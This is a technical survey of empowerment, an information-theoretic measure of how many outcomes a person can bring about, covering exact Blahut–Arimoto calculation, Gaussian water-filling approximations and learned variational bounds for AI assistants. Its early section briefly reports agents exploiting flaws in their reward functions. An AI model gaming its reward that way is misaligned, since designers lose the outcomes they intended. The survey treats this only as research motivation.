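# Measuring how many options a person has with a large or learned world model

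## What it means to measure how many options a person has

Some proposals have an AI assistant protect or enlarge the range of outcomes a person can bring about, and let the person choose among them, without deciding what the person wants. The assistant then needs a numerical measure of that range. The usual candidate is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). This quantity from information theory measures, in bits, how much influence an agent's actions could have on what happens later. It is simple to calculate for a person choosing among four doors, but much harder for a person running a business, because the assistant must use its own model of the world, which is large, learned from data and partly wrong.

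### Why an assistant might avoid inferring goals

Many AI systems learn by pursuing a reward function, a rule that scores what happens. The specification problem is the difficulty of writing an objective that, when optimised, produces what its designers intended. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the designers to the sorcerer's apprentice, whose broom fetches water exactly as ordered and floods the house. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points to many examples of agents that exploit flaws in their reward functions, typically with unintended but harmless results.

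One response is to stop writing the objective by hand and let the machine learn it from the person. In an assistance game, a standard formal setting for this, a person and a robot work towards a common reward that only the person knows, and the robot infers it from what the person does. To do this, the robot needs a human model, an account of how someone with a given goal would act. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, describe two ways the inference can fail. The human model may be false, for instance because it assumes that people mostly pick the better action and err at random, when their errors are systematic. The true goal may also be missing from those the robot considers. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) adds that people may not know their own goals, or may change them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) cites earlier work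 for a more basic worry, that human goals are non-identifiable, meaning that the available evidence does not settle which goal a person has.

Du and colleagues used a small simulation to show how inferring a person's goal can go wrong. A simulated person stands in the middle of a grid, surrounded by four blocks too heavy to move, and an assistant that cannot see the person's goal moves blocks out of the way. When the assistant chose between two candidate goals and one was correct, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials, taking 2.57 steps on average. When neither candidate was correct, the success rate fell to 55%. When every space in the grid was a candidate, it was 50%. In the failed trials, the assistant put a block on the goal and the person waited beside it. This gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal, so they stayed stuck. An assistant that increased the person's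 empowerment instead succeeded in every trial, but the person took more steps, 4.8 on average.

This shows that the failure can happen, but it is little evidence of how often it would, since the researchers designed the grid to produce it and a real person would probably do something other than wait. The extra steps are also a drawback, and inference works better when the list of goals is short and correct.

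The same motive underlies work on assistants built on language models. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) start from a problem familiar to programmers. The assistant offers a large block of code, and the user accepts it but then has to fix the part that rests on a wrong guess about the program's purpose. Asking the user first would avoid the guess but cause constant interruptions. The researchers would rather have the assistant write the predictable code and return control to the user when there is a real decision to make.

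### States, actions and the assistant's model

A state is a description of the situation at one moment. An action is something an agent can do in that state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and every agent's action. When a person $h$ and an assistant $r$ both act, $P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r)$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ if the person does $a_h$ and the assistant does $a_r$.

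The assistant's own conduct is therefore part of the person's circumstances. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, make this explicit by averaging over what the assistant will do. If $\pi_r(a_r \mid s)$ is the probability that the assistant takes action $a_r$ in state $s$, then what the person faces is

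$$p(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r).$$

A robot that tends to lock doors lowers the person's influence through this formula even if it never touches the person.

In a toy example, the transition probabilities are given. In other settings, an AI system has to rely on its world model, which represents states, actions and how actions change states. It needs this model even if it doesn't try to infer people's goals. For example, the approach in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* doesn't require knowing anyone's actual goal, but it still assumes a structural understanding of the dynamics and a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal.

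### From entropy to empowerment

Counting the actions available to a person is a poor measure of influence, because many actions may lead to the same outcome. Du and colleagues describe a robot that controls four doors, A to D. Door A is too small for the person, and D leads to the same place as C, so opening all four lets the person reach no more places than opening only B and C. A useful measure has to count the distinct outcomes the person can reach, and give partial credit when an action works only some of the time.

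Information theory provides such a count. Its founder, Claude Shannon, studied how a sender transmits a signal to a receiver through a noisy channel. Here the person's action is the signal sent, the later state is the signal received, and the world is the channel.

The entropy of an uncertain quantity measures, in bits, how uncertain it is. If a state $S$ takes the value $s$ with probability $p(s)$, then

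$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s).$$

Four equally likely rooms have an entropy of 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions suffice to find the right one. A room that is certain has an entropy of zero. Mutual information is the number of bits, on average, that one variable tells about another. Between an action $A$ and a later state $S$ it is

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A),$$

the uncertainty about the state before one learns the action, less the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

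Suppose that each of four doors always opens onto its own room, and that a person picks each door equally often. The room the person enters has 2 bits of entropy before the choice and none after it, so the mutual information between the door and the room is 2 bits.

Now let the person take the first door half of the time and share the other half equally among the rest. The mutual information falls to about 1.79 bits, although the doors are as they were. To measure what the doors afford, one has to remove the effect of habit, and channel capacity does so by taking the largest mutual information that any distribution over actions can produce:

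$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2011), a set of workshop slides, contains an extreme case. Of 101 actions, 100 lead to one state and the last leads to another. An agent that picks actions uniformly at random almost always ends up in the first state, and the mutual information is 0.055 nats, or about 0.08 bits. The capacity is one bit, because the agent could choose the last action half the time, making both states equally likely.

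This calculation uses a distribution over actions, called the source distribution, only to probe the channel. Du and colleagues note that it never generates behaviour directly, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the maximising behaviour as a way to score a state, which is different from predicting what the person will do. The formula also doesn't include a goal.

Klyubin and colleagues applied capacity to sequences of actions. Their empowerment at a state $s$, over $n$ steps, is

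$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\ldots,a_n)} I(A_1,\ldots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s),$$

the maximum, over all distributions of $n$-step action sequences, of the mutual information between the sequence and the final state. The number $n$ is the horizon, how far ahead outcomes count. When every action has a certain result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different states within reach. On an empty grid where an agent can stay put or step to a neighbouring cell, it can reach 5 cells in one step and 61 in five, so its five-step empowerment is $\log_2 61$, about 5.93 bits.

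Noise is what makes capacity more than a count. Take two buttons, one to turn on a red lamp and one a green lamp, each of which works 90% of the time and otherwise produces the other's result. By symmetry the best source distribution presses them equally often, which makes the two lamps equally likely and gives the outcome 1 bit of entropy. Knowing the button still leaves a 10% doubt about the lamp. The entropy of that doubt is

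$$h(0.1) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

and so the empowerment is $1 - h(0.1)$, about 0.53 bits. Raising 2 to that power turns it back into a number of options, about 1.44. If each button worked only half of the time, pressing one or the other would make no difference and the empowerment would be zero.

In their original definition, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv measured the channel to the agent's own sensor reading, whereas most later authors use the state of the world. *Empowerment*, a companion paper, explains this choice with the example of someone who turns a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions are the same if the outcome is only which page lies open, but they differ if it includes what the reader sees and feels while turning the page.

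The choice can change the numbers a good deal. In the grid, an agent near a box that it can push has up to 7.79 bits over five steps, because it controls the box's position as well as its own. If the sensor reading leaves out the box, the figure is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if the box were not there. When an agent scores its own situation, its sensors determine which differences between states count, but an assistant that scores someone else's situation has to decide which ones count, and its world model reflects that decision.

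### Potential and effective influence

Empowerment, as defined in 2005, is a maximum over all the ways the agent might act. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity *potential empowerment* to distinguish it from *effective empowerment*, the mutual information that one way of acting produces. The paper credits the distinction to earlier work by Capdepuy. Effective empowerment can equal potential empowerment but never exceed it.

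In the two-button example, a person has a potential empowerment of 0.53 bits whatever their habits, because both buttons remain available. If they press red nine times in ten and green otherwise, their effective empowerment is about 0.21 bits. If they always press red, it is zero, because an observer who already knows the habit learns nothing about the lamp from seeing the press.

Maximising potential empowerment also leads to different behaviour from maximising effective empowerment. Ji and colleagues picture a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that seeks states of high potential empowerment walks to the top, where many trails begin, and has reason to stay there. An agent that maximises effective empowerment goes down, taking different trails on different occasions.

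*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses the effective version because an assistant in training sees samples of what the person currently does, but none of what a more capable person would do in the same situation. The paper also presents it as an advantage that the assistant supports the outcomes the person's own behaviour tends towards, rather than every possible outcome. The drawback is that a person who always presses red scores zero.

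Measures also differ in when the agent chooses its actions. In open-loop action, the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance, as in the 2005 formula, while in closed-loop action it responds to what happens along the way. Suppose a lever turns a lamp on in one position and off in the other, a coin toss decides which position does which, and the person sees the coin before pulling the lever. If only the lamp's state counts as an outcome, open-loop empowerment is zero, because any position chosen in advance lights the lamp half of the time. Closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit, because a person who looks at the coin first can choose whether the lamp is on or off.

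To compute the closed-loop version, Ji and colleagues replace the action sequence with a label $z$, where each value of $z$ names a policy, a rule for what to do in each state. They then measure the information between $z$ and a later state. They also replace the fixed horizon with a random stopping time, so that a discount factor sets how strongly later states count. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that allowing responses can only raise the maximum, because a fixed sequence is itself one of the available policies. People do look at the coin, so an open-loop figure will tend to understate what they can do when chance is involved.

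### Option value

Klyubin and colleagues sum up the advice implicit in their measure as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Economists give a different reason for doing so, which leads to a different measure. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in an article of the same year, studied irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. Option value in their sense is the expected gain from keeping choices open until one knows more.

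Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest model. There are two periods. Development in the first period is permanent, while preservation leaves both courses open in the second, by which time the owner has learnt what each is worth. Let $B_0$ be the second-period benefit of preserved land and $B_1$ that of developed land, both unknown at the start. The option value is

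$$E[\max\{B_0, B_1\}] - \max\{E[B_0], E[B_1]\},$$

where $E$ stands for the average over what one might learn. The first term belongs to an owner who waits, learns and then picks the better course. The second belongs to an owner who picks the course that looks better on average today. The difference is never negative.

Suppose a person can choose one of two projects, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, independently of the other. Committing to either one now is worth 5 on average. Keeping both open until their values are known is worth 7.5 on average, because the person gets 10 unless both projects are worth 0, which happens one time in four. The option value is the difference, 2.5, and waiting is better if the person loses less than that from the delay.

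The gain does not come from a dislike of risk, since the calculation uses plain averages. It comes from learning. The OECD lists the chance to gather new information as a necessary element alongside uncertainty and irreversibility, and without it the 2.5 disappears. (Economists often call this quantity quasi-option value, to keep it apart from an older notion that does depend on risk aversion. Fisher argues that it is equivalent to the value of postponing an investment in the theory of Dixit and Pindyck. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* disputes his proof, and finds in the Dixit–Pindyck value a second component, which postponement would have even without uncertainty.)

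For a person, the unknown benefits are the things the person may turn out to want, and calculating the option value requires a probability distribution over them. The result depends on that distribution. If the two projects always succeed or fail together, waiting is worth 5, the same as committing, so the option value is zero. If the second project is worth 0 or 1 instead of 0 or 10, the option value is 0.25.

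Empowerment is 1 bit in all of these cases, because the person can bring about either of two outcomes. An assistant can compute this from the transition probabilities without assuming anything about what the person wants. This makes the measure attractive to anyone who distrusts goal inference, though it is disputed whether it avoids the specification problem or only moves it. Because the measure ignores what the person wants, adding a fifth door to the four raises their empowerment from 2 bits to 2.32, even if nobody will ever have a reason to enter the room behind it and the door's option value is therefore zero.

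## Exact calculation in small known worlds

Suppose an assistant's world model is correct and small enough to list every action and outcome. To calculate a person's empowerment, the assistant still has to find the source distribution that gives the largest mutual information. We could find it by symmetry for the two buttons, but that doesn't work for most channels. The standard method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972.

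### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

The algorithm begins with some weight on every action, usually the same weight, and repeatedly moves weight towards the actions whose results stand out. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – An Introduction*, set out how to apply it to empowerment. Let $p_k(a)$ be the weight on action $a$ in round $k$, and $p(s \mid a)$ the probability that $a$ leads to state $s$. The weights imply an overall probability for each state,

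$$q_k(s) = \sum_a p_k(a)\, p(s \mid a).$$

Each action then gets a score, in bits, for how far its results differ from this overall mixture:

$$d_k(a) = \sum_s p(s \mid a) \log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{q_k(s)}.$$

An action scores zero if its results exactly match the mixture. The algorithm finishes the round by multiplying each weight by $2^{d_k(a)}$ and rescaling the weights so that they add up to one. No starting weight may be zero, because multiplication would leave it at zero.

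The scores also show how close the calculation is to the true capacity $C$. In every round,

$$\sum_a p_k(a)\, d_k(a) \;\le\; C \;\le\; \max_a d_k(a).$$

The left side is the mutual information that the current weights produce, which cannot exceed $C$, the maximum over all weights. The right side is the highest score, which is at least as large as any weighted average of the scores. With the best possible weights, that average equals $C$ plus a nonnegative penalty for using the mixture $q_k$ in place of the best mixture, so the highest score is at least $C$.

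In a world with three actions, A always leads to state $x$, B always leads to $y$, and C leads to either with equal probability. If the actions have equal weights, $x$ and $y$ are equally likely, so A and B score 1 bit each and C scores zero. The algorithm doubles the weights on A and B, leaves C's weight alone, and then rescales all three. The two states remain equally likely after each update, so the scores never change.

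| Updates | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0.800 | 1 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 0.889 | 1 |
| 9 | 512/1025 | 512/1025 | 1/1025 | 0.999 | 1 |

The lower bound rises towards the true value of 1 bit as C's weight approaches zero. C is a good action to take, but having it available gives the person no more control over the outcome. Salge and colleagues stop the algorithm after a set number of rounds, or when the estimate has almost stopped changing. It is safer to stop when the gap between the upper and lower bounds is small, because the remaining error can't be larger than that gap.

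When each action has only one possible result, one update is enough. The update divides each action's weight by $q_k(s)$, where $s$ is the state the action leads to. Every reachable state then has the same total weight, so the estimate becomes the logarithm of the number of reachable states. In the earlier example with 101 actions, a single update raises the estimate from 0.08 bits to exactly 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues' first example was a maze of 10 by 10 cells, in which five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits at the worst position, where the agent could reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits at the best, where it could reach 46.

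### The cost of a longer horizon

To look several steps ahead, the algorithm treats each sequence of actions as a single action. With five actions available at each step, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps, 9,765,625 of 10, about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ of 20 and about $8 \times 10^{69}$ of 100. At 20 steps, a computer that handled a billion sequences a second would take more than a day to complete one round for one starting state.

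In a world without chance, two action sequences that end in the same state are interchangeable, so a computer can keep a list of the states reached so far and extend it one step at a time. For example, an agent on an empty grid can reach 20,201 cells in 100 steps, which are easy to list. In a noisy world, each sequence leads to a probability distribution over final states, and two sequences are interchangeable only if their distributions match. This makes it hard to avoid evaluating each sequence separately.

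Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, ran the exact algorithm for an agent on a 5-by-5 grid where food comes and goes at two opposite corners. The agent loses energy with each step and can tell whether a corner has food only by standing there. Its situation includes its position, its energy and its beliefs about both corners, with the beliefs rounded to the nearest tenth. The researchers' settings allow about 94,000 combinations. For each combination, they listed all 3,125 five-step sequences and ran the algorithm separately, typically for about 50 rounds.

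The corners are eight steps apart, so an agent at one corner could not count anything it might do at the other. It settled near one food source and explored little, which the researchers attribute to the short horizon. They did not try a horizon of 10 steps, which would have covered both corners, because there would have been 3,125 times as many sequences for each situation.

### People who respond to what happens

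These counts are for open-loop action, and a person who can react to results has far more plans available. Suppose there are five possible actions at each step, and each action can have either of two visible results. A complete 10-step plan then needs one instruction for the first move and one for each sequence of results that could precede a later move, for a total of 1,023 instructions. This makes about $10^{715}$ possible plans, compared with fewer than ten million fixed sequences.

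Reacting also spoils mutual information as a measure of influence. If someone puts up an umbrella whenever it rains, the umbrella carries information about the weather without controlling it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore define closed-loop empowerment with directed information, which counts, at each step, only what the actions so far tell about the next state once the earlier states are known:

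$$I(A \to S) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_1,\ldots,A_t;\, S_t \mid S_0,\ldots,S_{t-1}).$$

The capacity is the largest value that any way of reacting can produce over $T$ steps. It is at most $T\log_2|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, because each step can convey at most the choice of one action.

Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make the calculation much more complex and, in most scenarios, to change the result little. They also credit Capdepuy with the observation that directed information could simplify it. It does so when the person sees the full state and the whole path counts as the outcome. The sum then splits into separate steps, and a computer can work backwards from the end. Let $V_t(s)$ be the capacity at state $s$ with $t$ steps to go, and let $V_0(s)$ be zero. Then

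$$V_t(s) = \max_{p(a)} \Big[ I(A; S' \mid s) + \sum_{a,s'} p(a)\, p(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{t-1}(s') \Big],$$

where $S'$ is the next state. Each maximum involves only single actions, and Blahut–Arimoto can find it if one adds the expected later value to each action's score. For a fixed list of states, the work grows in proportion to the horizon.

However, this calculation counts routes as well as destinations. On the empty grid, a person can reach 841 cells in 20 steps, which is 9.7 bits. Counting paths gives 46.4 bits, because every different route to the same cell adds to the total. If only the final state should count, or if the person cannot see the full state, the sum can no longer be split this way, and the calculation must again cover the enormous set of plans.

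### Horizons that are too long

A longer horizon can make the measure less useful, even if computers are fast enough to calculate it. Given 100 steps, an agent in the 10-by-10 maze can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores $\log_2 100$, about 6.64 bits, and the score no longer distinguishes a dead end from a crossroads. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that no situation is better for them than another. Every cell also scores the same if the outcome includes a record of every action taken, since each sequence then counts as a different result.

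A very short horizon also fails, because over one step an agent in a small room whose walls are just out of reach has the same empowerment as one in an open field. A horizon of five steps worked well in the maze, where cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all the others. Anthony and colleagues later found a similar relationship in random networks and in a grid with a box to push, although it did not hold in the grid when the box was beyond the horizon. Nobody has a general rule for when nearby options are a good guide to distant ones.

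With a long horizon, the measure still falls when a person permanently loses options. Suppose the maze has a one-way door into a closed room of 10 cells. An agent in the room scores at most 3.32 bits at any horizon, while one outside scores 6.64 at a long horizon. An assistant using a long horizon would therefore keep a person from getting trapped, but it could turn a five-minute errand into an all-day one without changing its measure.

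### Pruning and sampling

Discarding most of the sequences can extend the horizon. Salge and colleagues describe a method by Anthony and colleagues that lists all sequences of a few steps, keeps those that contribute most to empowerment, and extends these by a few more steps. If it kept 20 sequences after each block of five steps, it would examine about 1.2 million candidates over 100 steps instead of $8 \times 10^{69}$. A little noise helps because it favours sequences that end far apart over sequences that end in neighbouring cells. The method requires a model that can simulate every candidate. It can also discard steps that only become useful later. For example, if a person has to walk to a drawer before finding the key in it, the method may discard the walk before the key has added to empowerment.

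Continuous quantities such as position and speed are harder to handle, because an agent that could set a position with perfect precision and read it back without error could send unlimited information, so its empowerment would be infinite. One can divide the range into bins, but the boundaries distort the result. If positions are rounded to whole numbers, an agent that moves in steps of 0.2 seems to have more influence at 1.5 than at 1.0, because only at 1.5 can a single step change the rounded value. The usual remedy is to add noise to the model, so that outcomes too close together count as the same. The number of options then depends partly on the amount of noise.

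Jung, Polani and Stone took this approach in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. They randomly sampled each action's outcomes to estimate the scores in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. This requires a model that gives the probability of any outcome under any action, and in practice they assumed Gaussian noise. They used Gaussian process regression to learn unknown transition probabilities from experience.

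They tested the method with a controller that chose actions leading to states of higher empowerment. The controller swung a pendulum up from rest and balanced it upright without being given that goal. Harder tests included riding a simulated bicycle and controlling a double pendulum with a motor only at its middle joint. Sampling removes the bins, but the method still compares every sample with every candidate sequence, so 1,000 sequences with 100 samples each require calculating 100 million probabilities. According to Salge and colleagues, all of the applications had to run offline and were too slow for a working robot.

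### Gaussian channels and water-filling

A much faster method avoids listing sequences at all. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of empowerment in the continuous domain*, treat the effect of a sequence as a linear function plus noise,

$$S = TA + Z,$$

where $A$ is now the whole sequence written as a list of numbers, $Z$ is Gaussian noise and the matrix $T$ gives the change in each part of the final state for a small change in each action. This assumes that doubling a push doubles its effect, at least for small pushes. One also has to limit the average squared size of the actions, known as the power $P$, since a person who could push without limit would overcome any noise.

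A standard operation, singular value decomposition, separates the matrix into independent directions. In each direction $i$, a push of size 1 moves the state by $\sigma_i$. If the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, the capacity is

$$C = \max_{P_i} \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \sigma_i^2 P_i\right), \qquad \sum_i P_i \le P.$$

The water-filling algorithm finds the best way to divide the power. It gives power first to the most responsive direction. Once the returns there have fallen to those of the next direction, it divides further power between the two.

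Suppose that the squared gains in one state are $\sigma_1^2 = 4$ and $\sigma_2^2 = 1$. With a total power of 0.5, all of it goes to the first direction and the capacity is 0.79 bits. With 2.75, the first direction gets 1.75 and the second gets 1, for a capacity of 2 bits. In another state, both squared gains are 2.5, and the capacity is 0.70 bits at the lower power and 2.15 bits at the higher, so a weak agent has more influence in the first state but a strong agent has more in the second.

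Salge and colleagues found such reversals in their test problem, a pendulum. Hanging straight down was a poor position with a weak motor, but with a stronger motor and a suitable time step it became a local peak of empowerment, and a controller could leave the pendulum there. An assistant using this method on behalf of a person would have to decide how strong the person is, and that decision could change which situation it prefers.

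The calculation takes one matrix decomposition per state, and a longer horizon adds columns to the matrix instead of multiplying the number of action sequences. But a linear approximation tends to miss abrupt gains in ability, such as coming within reach of a box that one can push. Salge and colleagues warn that it blurs the changes that empowerment is good at detecting. The approximation also becomes less accurate as the time step lengthens. In another paper, Salge, Glackin and Polani extended the method to several agents with state-dependent noise, which is closer to the situation of a person and an assistant. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) developed an efficient algorithm for control systems in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* and tested it on several benchmark problems.

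Someone still has to supply the matrix. Salge and colleagues obtained it from known equations or by fitting a line to samples. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, trained neural networks to produce it for each state. Other networks translate states and action sequences into a simpler internal code, in which the relation between them is approximately linear even if it is not in the original measurements. The researchers then apply water-filling to the learned matrix. (Their printed formula has $\sigma_i$ where the standard result has $\sigma_i^2$, as does the formula in Salge and colleagues' introduction. If $\sigma_i$ is a singular value, this changes the number of bits.)

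Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a ball in a box, a pendulum, a pole on a moving cart and a simulated one-legged hopper robot. It consistently brought the pendulum upright, while two methods that learn lower bounds on empowerment did not. It also worked when its only input was two 64-by-64-pixel images of the pendulum. The hopper was the largest problem. Its horizon was 64 steps, so even five discrete actions per step would give more than $10^{44}$ sequences. The learned policy kept the hopper standing, whereas random actions let it fall.

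These results are better evidence that the method finds stable positions than that it counts options accurately. The "analytical" values for the pendulum come from the same kind of linear approximation, over three steps, so comparing against them cannot show how much error the approximation introduces. The hopper had no independent value to compare against. A controller only needs the method to rank nearby states correctly, but an assistant that weighs a large loss for one person against small gains for others also needs the sizes of the differences to be right.

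### Using one plan to probe and to act

In most of this work, the actions used to measure empowerment are separate from those the agent carries out. The linear methods typically calculate empowerment from the effects small pushes would have if the agent otherwise did nothing, then use its slope to choose a real action. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) instead measures empowerment around the actions the agent is considering. The controller simulates many candidate action sequences and uses water-filling to calculate how much influence small changes to each sequence would have on the final state. It uses these scores to improve the plan, carries out the first action and repeats the process. This method needs only first derivatives of the dynamics, whereas the earlier controllers needed second derivatives.

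The method still relies on a model that can simulate the consequences, on the linear approximation and on Gaussian noise. The researchers tested it with four planning algorithms on a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a double pendulum, using 10 random seeds for each. After an initial period for swinging up, they measured the share of time the system spent within 0.1 radians of upright. With empowerment alone, that share was 23% to 59% on the single pendulum and 22% to 81% on the cart, but no more than 3% on the double pendulum. A reward for being upright failed on its own in every case because the planners almost never found a sequence of actions that earned it. Combining the two worked much better. The best results were 100% on both simpler systems and 86% on the double pendulum, although two of the four planners still scored zero on the double pendulum.

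The hopper was again the most complex system. It recovered from a fall and held a crouch without any instruction to stand, while the older kind of controller failed. Chung and colleagues report that the method needs many parallel simulations and is very sensitive to the horizon, and that a longer horizon does not reliably improve the result.

Merging the two sets of actions makes sense for a robot measuring its own influence, because the robot chooses the plan it measures around. An assistant does not choose the person's plan, so to measure the person's influence this way, it would have to predict what the person is about to do. That would require a model of the human, which was not needed with the original source distribution.

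## Learned lower bounds on influence

An assistant that watches a person through a camera has no list of possible outcomes and no equations for how the person's actions change them, but it may have many examples of actions and the outcomes that followed. It can use these examples to train a neural network, called a decoder, to guess the action from the outcome. If the guesses are usually right, different actions must lead to different outcomes, and the accuracy of the guesses gives a lower bound on the person's influence.

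### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also write it as the uncertainty about the action before seeing the outcome, less the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

$$I(A;S') = H(A) - H(A \mid S').$$

(All of these probabilities also depend on the starting state, which the formulas leave out.) Whoever runs the calculation chooses the source distribution, so $H(A)$ is easy to find. The other term needs the true probability $p(a \mid s')$ that action $a$ led to outcome $s'$, which depends on how likely every other action was to produce the same outcome. In 2003, Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, put an arbitrary guess $q(a \mid s')$ in its place and showed that

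$$I(A;S') \;\ge\; H(A) + E\big[\log_2 q(a \mid s')\big],$$

where the average runs over actions and the outcomes they produce. Subtracting the right side from the left gives

$$\sum_{s'} p(s') \sum_a p(a \mid s') \log_2 \frac{p(a \mid s')}{q(a \mid s')}.$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The gap between the bound and the true value is therefore the decoder's average error, in bits.

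Suppose four equally likely actions lead to four different outcomes, two on the left and two on the right. The mutual information is 2 bits. If the decoder can distinguish left from right but nothing finer, it gives the true action a probability of one half every time. The average of $\log_2 q$ is then −1, and the bound is 1 bit, which corresponds to two options even though the person has four.

A confident but wrong decoder can make the bound negative, even though influence cannot be negative. If somebody rewires the four buttons after training, the decoder may put 97% probability on a wrong action and 1% on the right one, which gives a bound of $2 - 6.64 = -4.64$ bits. Barber and Agakov got some negative bounds when they tested a simple decoder on simulated mobile-phone signals, and they left those cases out of their plot.

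The bound can be estimated from examples of which outcomes occur, without calculating their probabilities. Training the decoder is ordinary classification, and every improvement in its average log-probability raises the bound. The final figure must be computed on new examples, because a decoder that has memorised its training data can produce an estimate above the true value.

To approach the channel capacity, one also has to improve the source distribution. Barber and Agakov alternate between training the decoder and adjusting whatever else can be controlled. For a fixed decoder, the best source distribution gives each action a weight proportional to 2 raised to the average of $\log_2 q(a \mid s')$ over that action's outcomes. With a perfect decoder, this is exactly the Blahut–Arimoto update. The exact algorithm also gives an upper bound, which shows when to stop. Without an upper bound,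 as with a learned decoder, the lower bound may have stopped rising because the person has no more influence or because the network cannot detect the rest.

### Empowerment from images

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) was the first paper to use this bound to estimate empowerment at a scale where exact calculation was impossible. The agent saw its surroundings as 20 by 20 pixel images. Even if every pixel were only black or white, there would be about $10^{120}$ possible images, far too many to list.

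The decoder predicts a five-step sequence one action at a time. It predicts the first action from the starting and final images, and each later action from those images and the previous action. Its computation therefore grows linearly with the number of steps, while the exact algorithm's grows exponentially. Another network learns to estimate the empowerment of any image directly, so after training a single evaluation is enough. Mohamed and Rezende fitted this network by least squares, so its output approximates the bound but may exceed the true empowerment.

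Mohamed and Rezende checked the method in worlds with at most 400 states, where they could also compute exact empowerment with Blahut–Arimoto. In three layouts, the estimated and exact maps looked alike, with peaks at the centre of a large room, at the middle of a cross-shaped room and near the doors between two rooms. For the two-room layout, they also plotted the estimates against the exact values, which ranged from roughly 1.5 to 3 nats, equivalent to between 4 and 20 distinct outcomes. The fitted line had a slope of 1 and lay 0.083 nats (0.12 bits) below the exact values, with an $R^2$ of 0.90. The paper also reports a correlation coefficient of 1.00, but this is probably the slope, since an $R^2$ of 0.90 implies a correlation of about 0.95.

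This is good accuracy for a network working from pixels, but it was measured in one small layout where only the agent moves. In the more interesting worlds, there were no exact values to check the estimates against. In one of them, empowerment was highest around a key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door that the key opened. In another, lava spread through a maze and the agent walled itself off with bricks. In a third, an agent rolling on a surface learned to keep away from a predator. The estimates were clearly useful for choosing actions, but an agent can choose well even when its estimates differ noticeably from the true values in bits.

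Mohamed and Rezende consider it an advantage that nobody has to decide which objects to include in the state description, because the image already contains everything in view. The choice of image still affects the result. A decoder trained on images will recover a sofa's position much more easily than whether a contract has been signed, because moving a sofa changes many pixels and signing a contract changes hardly any.

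The method also requires the agent to collect training data by drawing action sequences from the source distribution and carrying them out. A simulated agent can do this millions of times, but an assistant cannot have a person try random action sequences to learn their effects.

### Skills in place of action sequences

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, replaced fixed action sequences with skills, which are closed-loop policies that each have a label $z$. The agent picks a label, follows that policy until it stops, and receives the reward

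$$r = \log_2 q(z \mid s_0, s_f) - \log_2 p(z),$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state, $s_f$ is the final state and $q$ is a decoder that guesses the label. With $N$ equally likely skills, the reward is $\log_2 N$ if the decoder is certain and correct, and zero if it gives every skill the same probability. Its average is the Barber–Agakov bound, with skills as the input to the channel. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration*, raise 2 to this average to get an effective number of skills.

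Gregor and colleagues trained 30 skills in a grid where a random push followed one in five steps. After training, the skills ended in different small areas. A set of 30 skills can score at most 4.91 bits.

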